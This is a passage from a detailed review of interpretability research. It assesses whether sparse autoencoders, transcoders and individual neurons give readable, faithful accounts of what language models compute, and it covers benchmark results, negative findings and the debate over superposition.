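1. They find features that people can interpret.
2. Those features are the units that the model itself uses.
3. Researchers can steer a model by turning the features up or down.
4. The features help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

Anthropic stated the first and third claims outright but was more careful about the second. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they didn't think their features were completely monosemantic (limited to one concept each).

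About two weeks before the 2024 paper appeared, a critic of Anthropic's approach published ten predictions about it, each with a probability. The paper fulfilled three, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but not the other seven, one of which was finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as rival methods could. Every result the critic had considered more likely than not came true, and none of the others did. The critic then gave the paper $1-p$ points for each result it delivered and $-p$ for each it didn't, where $p$ was the predicted probability, for a total of −0.74. Since three results came true, the ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of expectations by less than one result. The accuracy of the forecast is more informative than the shortfall, because it shows that an outsider could already foresee that the next SAE paper would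 contain impressive examples but no comparison with other methods. Others replied that it was valuable just to learn that SAEs work on a large model, which few people outside the company could have tested.

### Interpretable features

People can't interpret 34 million features by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model describes a feature based on passages where it is active, and then a model uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions or a similar measure.

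SAE features usually score well on automated interpretability metrics. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the randomised-network control that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a further control, they gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

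In a random model, as with the random BERT that seemed to encode sentiment, each word keeps its own pattern of activations, and an SAE can learn a feature for that pattern. "Active on the word *coffee*" is an easy description to write and to check. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. One would expect this if trained models build up more abstract concepts. So an SAE can pick up something the model has learned, but the usual score doesn't detect it.

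In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with very few features (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on changing one fact about a city while leaving other facts alone (0.73 against 0.72).

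Some of these baselines were only partly random. In the most successful one, each dictionary item could move during training as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Within that limit, an item could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still change the items substantially. Stricter baselines did worse. With the dictionary frozen, the SAE's reconstruction explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. Only the concept-detection score was nearly unaffected. The experiments are good evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, but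 weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

### The model's own units

If an SAE's dictionary were a list of the units a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They found that the runs had only about 30% of their features in common, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

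A defender could reply that the model has far more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection of real features. Anthropic thought even its dictionary of 34 million items was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Testing this reply requires data whose true features are known, so Korznikov and colleagues created some. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE with the right level of sparsity and exactly 3,200 dictionary items, so the dictionary had room for every feature.

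In the more realistic version, some features occurred once in 16 activations and others about once in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, which researchers would normally consider good. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, or fewer than 300, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, because those matter most for reconstruction.

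In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variation. TopK's success shows that the true features could be recovered, but a good reconstruction doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered them.

Real activations may be easier or harder than this, because real features are correlated and nobody knows how many there are. The DeepMind team that later stepped back from SAEs also doubted whether models have a set of "true concepts". The claim that current SAEs list a model's own units has failed the tests so far. Some SAE features may still be the model's own units, since they turn up in run after run, but someone would have to show that the model uses them.

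### Steering with SAE features

The Golden Gate demonstration had no competitor. A user could have asked Claude to mention the bridge in every answer, and Anthropic didn't compare the two. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma-2 models. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model judged whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the answer followed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

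$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An answer that keeps bringing up the bridge without addressing the question therefore gets zero.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

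| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs performed much worse than prompting, and also worse than subtracting one average from another. Using labelled examples to choose the feature made SAEs much better at detection but no better at steering. Linear probes have an even larger gap between detection and steering, which is another case of information that a researcher can read but not easily use. However, the detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

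Wu, Arora and colleagues took their concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE features. These descriptions tend to be shallow and miss abstract concepts, so the test may have been less generous to SAEs than it sounds. The researchers said the shallow descriptions were at least part of the reason for SAEs' poor results, and suggested repeating the test once better labels were available.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed that suggestion. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and matched the feature to the tag it predicted best. They discarded rare tags, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score. This was a big improvement, since in AxBench LoRA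 had scored about 0.6 on the larger Gemma model and SAEs below 0.2. Prompting was still better.

However, the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used other concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automatic label. Easier concepts can't explain everything, since the gap between the method and prompting nearly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the concept appeared in the answer. The gap stayed wide with random features and their standard labels. The method also worked on both layers, although they had tuned it on only one.

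Researchers can train SAEs without labels, which is part of their appeal. But finding the right features here took thousands of labelled posts, which researchers could also use to train a competing method. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products anyway, and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think its value is in confirming what a feature does.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's demonstrations carry over to other models, using open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. Anthropic's original examples may be less fragile, but outsiders can't check because they don't have access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals.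 Still, the result agrees with AxBench, where stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions, and with Jørgensen and Hansen's decision to tune each feature separately.

### Practical tasks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Their team had released Gemma Scope, the open SAEs used in many of these tests. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make possible something that was difficult before. They expected SAEs to have an advantage in detecting harmful requests of a kind the detector hadn't seen in training, so they chose that task.

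They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2, some disguised with known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The test set used different sources and tricks, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. They expected an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a detector based on a few SAE features to respond to the real concept.

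The opposite happened. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it well but transferred less well to the new requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests, and almost unchanged on the familiar ones.

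SAEs helped reveal flaws in the data, a benefit that the scores don't reflect. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by using punctuation. Smith and colleagues fixed this and similar flaws before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

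Harmful intent is only one concept, and SAEs might represent it badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. They tested whether adding SAEs to five standard methods would help a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

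They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling up to half the examples or changing the kind of text. SAEs gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. SAEs helped find flawed datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same flaws by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team said that promising SAE results had repeatedly misled them at first, then disappeared once they looked harder for a strong baseline.

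### Can anyone tell which SAE is better?

While these results came in, engineers kept designing new SAEs and comparing them on SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks. Chanin examined six of its measures and found two unreliable:

- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the doctors are men. The benchmark removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
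- *Targeted probe perturbation* trains a separate classifier for each of several professions. It removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks how far the others are unaffected.

Chanin ran targeted probe perturbation five times on the same SAE, removing 50 features each time, and the scores varied by 23% of their average, compared with 0.2% for the most reliable measure. When Chanin removed 500 features, both scores fell as an SAE was trained for longer, as though an untrained SAE were better.

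The third check used artificial data with known features. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. When that benchmark removed 500 features, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true features.

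The most reliable measure is based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected for their negative result, but similar SAEs are hard to tell apart even with that measure. On several other measures, when the same four designs were trained from three different seeds, a different design scored best each time. If each design is tested only once, then, which one scores best is mostly luck. Some published improvements to SAEs may therefore not be real.

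On Chanin's artificial data, scores for detecting concepts with a few features also tracked the true quality of trained SAEs fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen SAEs do nearly as well as fully trained ones on such tests. These findings are compatible, because a test can rank trained SAEs roughly correctly and still give an SAE with a random dictionary almost the same score.

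### The defence of SAEs

Supporters object that these tests concern concepts people already had in mind, whereas an SAE might reveal something nobody was looking for. Losing to a probe on known concepts is weak evidence about whether SAEs can do this.

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in earlier research, made a different objection in an online discussion of the DeepMind results. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, classifiers built from a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether it helps to base a classifier on a few interpretable concepts, so a failure would count against the usefulness of interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular.

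Smith and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should outperform the alternatives. But their finding that SAE reconstructions lose relevant information is specific to SAEs. So are the results on random seeds and artificial data, which Marks's objection doesn't apply to.

Marks thought that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from discovering unexpected problems. Much of the rest, in his view, would come from situations where people know what is wrong but can't collect data to isolate it. In his example, a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If every doctor in the data is a man, no examples separate profession from gender. Marks and his co-authors still reduced the bias by removing the SAE features related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the text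 later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the success less impressive, but maintained that other methods would help little where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, given how much effort people could put into collecting data instead.

A third participant pointed out that a model may have its own concept that overlaps with "harmful intent" without matching it exactly. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, so it will score well on a test that uses human labels. A fairer test would compare how well each method predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request.

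The defence limits what the negative results prove, but it isn't positive evidence for SAEs. The question-mark feature was a real discovery that nobody had planned, but a simpler method turned out to be able to make such discoveries too. To show that SAEs are good at finding the unexpected, someone has to use an SAE to find a fact about a model, confirm it in another way, and show that people with other tools and the same amount of time tend to miss it. Exercises where teams audit a model for a hidden flaw come closest to this.

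### Transcoders and crosscoders

Anthropic has since moved on to related methods. A *transcoder* has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output $y$ of a part of the model, such as an MLP layer, from that part's input $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y-\hat{y}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder approximates a step in the computation. Researchers can link the features of successive transcoders into a graph of how the model reached an answer. Crosscoders, a related method, share one dictionary among many layers.

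The change of target addresses one weakness of SAEs, because the loss now depends on something the model does. But the sparsity penalty still favours short descriptions, and researchers still rely on language models to label the features. Korznikov and colleagues say their frozen baselines could also be applied to transcoders and crosscoders, but they haven't run those experiments. Smith and colleagues doubted that either method would change the field any time soon. One participant in the discussion with Marks liked the new graphs partly because their makers had given up on uncovering a "true basis" and accepted that people might have to adjust the results by hand.

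### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Many SAE features respond to something people can name | Separate teams found such features in Llama, Gemma and Pythia models | Confirmed |
| A high interpretability score shows that the model learned the feature | Features from random networks often score about as well | Refuted |
| An SAE's dictionary lists the model's own units | Different seeds give different dictionaries, and most SAEs missed over 90% of known features | Refuted |
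| A large enough SAE would list all of a model's features | Many researchers gave up on this without a test that settled it | Dropped |
| SAE features are good handles for steering | They work for selected features with individual tuning, but less well than prompting | Narrowed |
| SAEs lose to simple baselines at steering | True of prompting, but better labels greatly reduce the gap to fine-tuning | Narrowed |
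| SAEs help with practical tasks | No consistent gain in detecting concepts, some help in finding flawed data | Narrowed |
| Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation measure an SAE's quality | Scores can fall with training, and one ranks a perfect SAE below ordinary ones | Refuted |

None of these claims counts as replaced. Some laboratories now use transcoders instead of SAEs, but nobody has yet shown that transcoder features include the reliable SAE features or recur across seeds.

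### Why the field converged and then retreated

In the summer of 2024 there was hardly any evidence that SAEs outperformed other methods at anything useful, yet some newcomers to mechanistic interpretability thought SAEs were the only method. Theory was part of the attraction. If networks store features in superposition, a sparse dictionary looks like the natural way to separate them, though many different dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. The Golden Gate demonstration probably mattered more, because it was vivid and funny, it came from a very influential company, and anyone could try it.

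Who reported the results may have influenced the retreat more than it should have. AxBench appeared in January 2025 and the study of 113 tasks in February, but opinion shifted most visibly after the DeepMind post at the end of March. The shift could also have come from several negative results arriving within three months, with the DeepMind post happening to be the last. Smith and colleagues describe their own change of mind this way. They did not consider their experiment sufficient reason to change direction, and cited other teams' failures on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has surveyed researchers to find out what persuaded them.

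Many people drew a stronger conclusion than the post did. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were not useless, but that the field had probably invested too much in them and future work should concentrate on understanding their flaws. Marks suggested that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had a lot to reconsider, while those who had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations had much less. The abrupt change of mood delayed some useful work. The AxBench paper had itself raised the possibility in January 2025 that poor labels were holding SAEs back, but Jørgensen and Hansen's partial answer didn't appear until May 2026.

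## Evidence withdrawn by its author: single neurons and superposition

Much of the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders came from a belief that individual neurons are mostly unreadable. Two findings about an image classifier helped spread that belief, and in October 2026 one of the people who published them withdrew both. Researchers had changed their minds about single neurons once before.

### Neurons that prefer one class

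A neuron that is active only on pictures of dogs looks important, much like the unit that Radford and colleagues found for sentiment. Researchers can measure such a preference with the neuron's *class selectivity* (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe):

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that has the same average on every class scores 0.

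In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in image classifiers and found that the highly selective ones mattered no more to accuracy than the rest. Selective neurons might still have been necessary for learning, so in 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an added loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Networks could lose much of their selectivity and stay almost as accurate, and some classified new images better with less selectivity. Making networks more selective reduced their accuracy.

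The experiments show that a neuron with an obvious name may contribute little, so anyone who counts readable neurons should also check what the network does with them. They don't show that neurons are unreadable. A neuron that detects fur has low class selectivity, because many animals have fur, but it is easy to describe.

### Two exhibits from one image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014. Reverse engineering it was "the original project of mechanistic interpretability", according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). One of the main tools was *feature visualisation*, which produces a picture of what a neuron responds to. The researcher starts with random noise $x$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the neuron's activation $a$:

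$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative to score the pixels of an existing image, whereas feature visualisation uses it to make a new one. Without further constraints the result often looks like static, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking images, and their choice of rules affects what they see. The picture also shows only an extreme case. If a neuron responds to two kinds of object, the picture may contain bits of both without revealing what they have in common.

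"Zoom In", a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, described a puzzling neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron.

The other was a circuit in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread, in the next layer, over a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata, who had found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" as a particular combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover the car feature. This would save space. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photo, it is usually clear which one the combination stands for. "Zoom In" called the phenomenon superposition.

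### How superposition came to justify SAEs

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. To measure a feature's strength, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the two false readings. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, their readings are each 0.5, half the true strength, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur together.

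There is much more room in higher dimensions, because random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1 and all the directions are random, the typical interference with a reading in $n$ dimensions is about

$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

With 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, 20 active features cause interference of about 0.09, which is easy to ignore next to a true reading of 1, but 1,000 active features cause interference of about 0.66.

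In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained toy networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare. This showed that superposition can happen, and under what conditions, but it couldn't show that superposition was why a given neuron in InceptionV1 or a language model looked confusing.

Many researchers nevertheless adopted superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. If features overlap, every neuron takes part in many of them, and researchers have to separate the features before studying anything else. SAEs were meant to do that. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, Olah later recalled that he would once have named superposition as the most important open problem in the field. The early evidence from language models also pointed to superposition.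 In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Lawrence Chan warned in 2024, in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network represents one feature by making two neurons positive, and another by making the first positive and the second negative. Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons and the features' directions are at right angles. Chan also suggested that the network might represent features non-linearly, or might build representations compositionally without having separate features.

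*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the network's early layers. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had already found among the neurons. So looking at neurons one by one had missed real features. But the same result could occur without superposition, if the features just don't align with individual neurons.

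### Cammarata's reanalysis

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, subtitled his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* "a working hypothesis". Its claims vary widely in how well they are supported. The best supported concern InceptionV1, where he says that he and his co-authors misread both examples in "Zoom In".

The neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Unlike the description "cats and cars", this reading implies that the neuron should respond to other objects with the same shape and stop responding to cats and cars when the shape is removed from them.

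The car circuit fails as evidence of superposition for a more basic reason. If the network were storing "car" among the dog neurons, something later in the network would have to read the combination, and Cammarata found that nothing does. He now considers the circuit a case of ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only circuit of its kind in "Zoom In" and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

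That leaves the last layer of InceptionV1, where the original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. If this was because the network had run out of neurons and packed unrelated things together, another network of the same size should have the same problem. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He attributes the original problem to flaws in the design, and says weak interpretability tools made it look worse.

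Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things. In larger networks, these neurons split into neurons for specific kinds. He has put the retrained network online, so readers can check his judgements about what is easy to interpret.

#### Recursive generalisation

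To explain the polysemantic neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes a process he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new features during training from those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the features it detects were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they too had expanded to related features.

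This claim is about training, which interpretability researchers rarely study. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most circuit work describes what a model computes without examining why the computation developed. Recursive generalisation would be one explanation for why it did.

The explanation may be impossible to disprove, because people are good at finding a link between any two topics. As a control, researchers could take one job from each of two different neurons, ask people to connect them with a plausible growth story, and see how often they succeed. If they succeed about as often as with two jobs of the same neuron, the stories explain nothing. Watching a neuron acquire its jobs in the predicted order, as Cammarata did in some cases, is better evidence than a story made up afterwards.

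#### The audit of a language model

The claims about language models attracted more attention and have weaker support. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the incoming activations $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

The first factor acts as a gate, since SiLU is close to zero when $g\cdot x$ is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign, so when the neuron adds $a$ times a fixed direction to the residual stream, it can push the stream either way along that direction. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides separately and calls them *poles*.

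In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to ignore. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Counting by pole also makes the result look better, because a neuron with unrelated jobs on its two sides could count as two poles with one job each.

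Cammarata says he removed the overall score from the essay, then put it back because early readers felt lost without one. He advises against relying on it too much. Poor tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", and the labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

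### Testing the neurons of one model

About three weeks later, Goodfire released a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Curt Tigges also led the sentiment study in GPT-2 small and the study of circuits across Pythia models. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model. Each layer has many small MLPs, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

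They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, it would have risen by 0.058, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token would have fallen by about 6%.

They then traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the companion's claim is more modest than the essay's title.

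Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token. The team ablated the neuron, put the guesses in place of its activations, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.
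- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because random text seldom has anything to do with a neuron's topic. A description that just says "Colorado" would do well. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would be harder. The simulation test is more demanding because it asks whether the description captures what the network needs from the neuron. If $L$ stands for the model's loss, the score is roughly

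$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{best possible}}}$$

and it came to 73%. But that figure covers only stretches of text where the neuron is highly active, and the bottom of the fraction is the damage that simulation could have repaired at best, which may be less than all of it.

Other researchers had already begun to study neurons again. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, showed that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of the neurons themselves.

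### Does the result hold in other models?

The companion's sparsity figures come from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and counted how many neurons it needed per token. These are their results for the models without experts.

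| Family | Size (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. Explaining a single prediction can mean dealing with 286,000 neurons, which is far too many to read one by one.

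The check also makes Goodfire's own figure look less impressive. Each layer of the model also has an expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. When inneratom-ai included these experts, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. If the router sends an expert only one kind of token, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not apply to it.

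These measurements don't show what the neurons represent. A network could use few neurons per token even if each neuron had a dozen unrelated functions. The group has promised a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly, and its results would bear on the essay's main claim much more than the sparsity results do.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

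Whether a neuron has one function or several depends on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same. The early work on polysemantic neurons looked mostly at inputs, so some of its disagreement with newer work is about what to measure.

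### Can a model know more facts than it has neurons?

The strongest reason to believe in superposition comes from language models and never depended on InceptionV1. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher previously at FAR.AI and Apollo Research, accepts the V-shape reading and calls it an important contribution, but still thinks superposition is more likely than not. Language models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he doesn't see how they could if every neuron had a single meaning.

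He also objects to some of Cammarata's experiments, in which a retrained layer had as few as ten neurons. Superposition works only with many dimensions. Two random directions in ten dimensions typically overlap by about 0.3, so even one other active feature would interfere seriously, and a network would be unlikely to use superposition there. The objection is weaker for the retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer became readable without changing size.

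Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. It is that models compress features in the residual stream, but not in their neurons, for four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more.
3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it saved.
4. A method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

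The second reason is easy to see in GPT-2 small, where each token has 768 numbers in the residual stream but passes through 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers. The fourth is less independent than it looks, because the method comes from Goodfire and Linsefors co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues).

If Linsefors is right, SAEs keep part of their original justification, because researchers often apply them to the residual stream, and readable neurons wouldn't make the stream readable. Heimersheim likewise separates *representation* in superposition (storing many features in few dimensions) from *computation* in superposition (computing more functions than there are neurons). Evidence about neurons bears mainly on computation in superposition.

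A network can also store many facts without either kind of packing, because neurons can work in combination. A thousand neurons can form more than 166 million groups of three. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. Heimersheim also expects computation to be spread across neurons, which he considers a reason to doubt that studying them individually will be enough. Cammarata himself says it remains open how much combinations matter. To settle the question, someone would have to show either that the related concepts are enough to determine the fact, or that the network relies on combinations nobody can make sense of.

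The whole debate assumes that a feature is a direction in the activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. John Hewitt, who had worked on the syntax probe and the control tasks, trained one steering vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if features simply add up and scaling a vector only strengthens its effect. But Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiment shows that such effects are possible, not how common they normally are.

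### Reactions and interests

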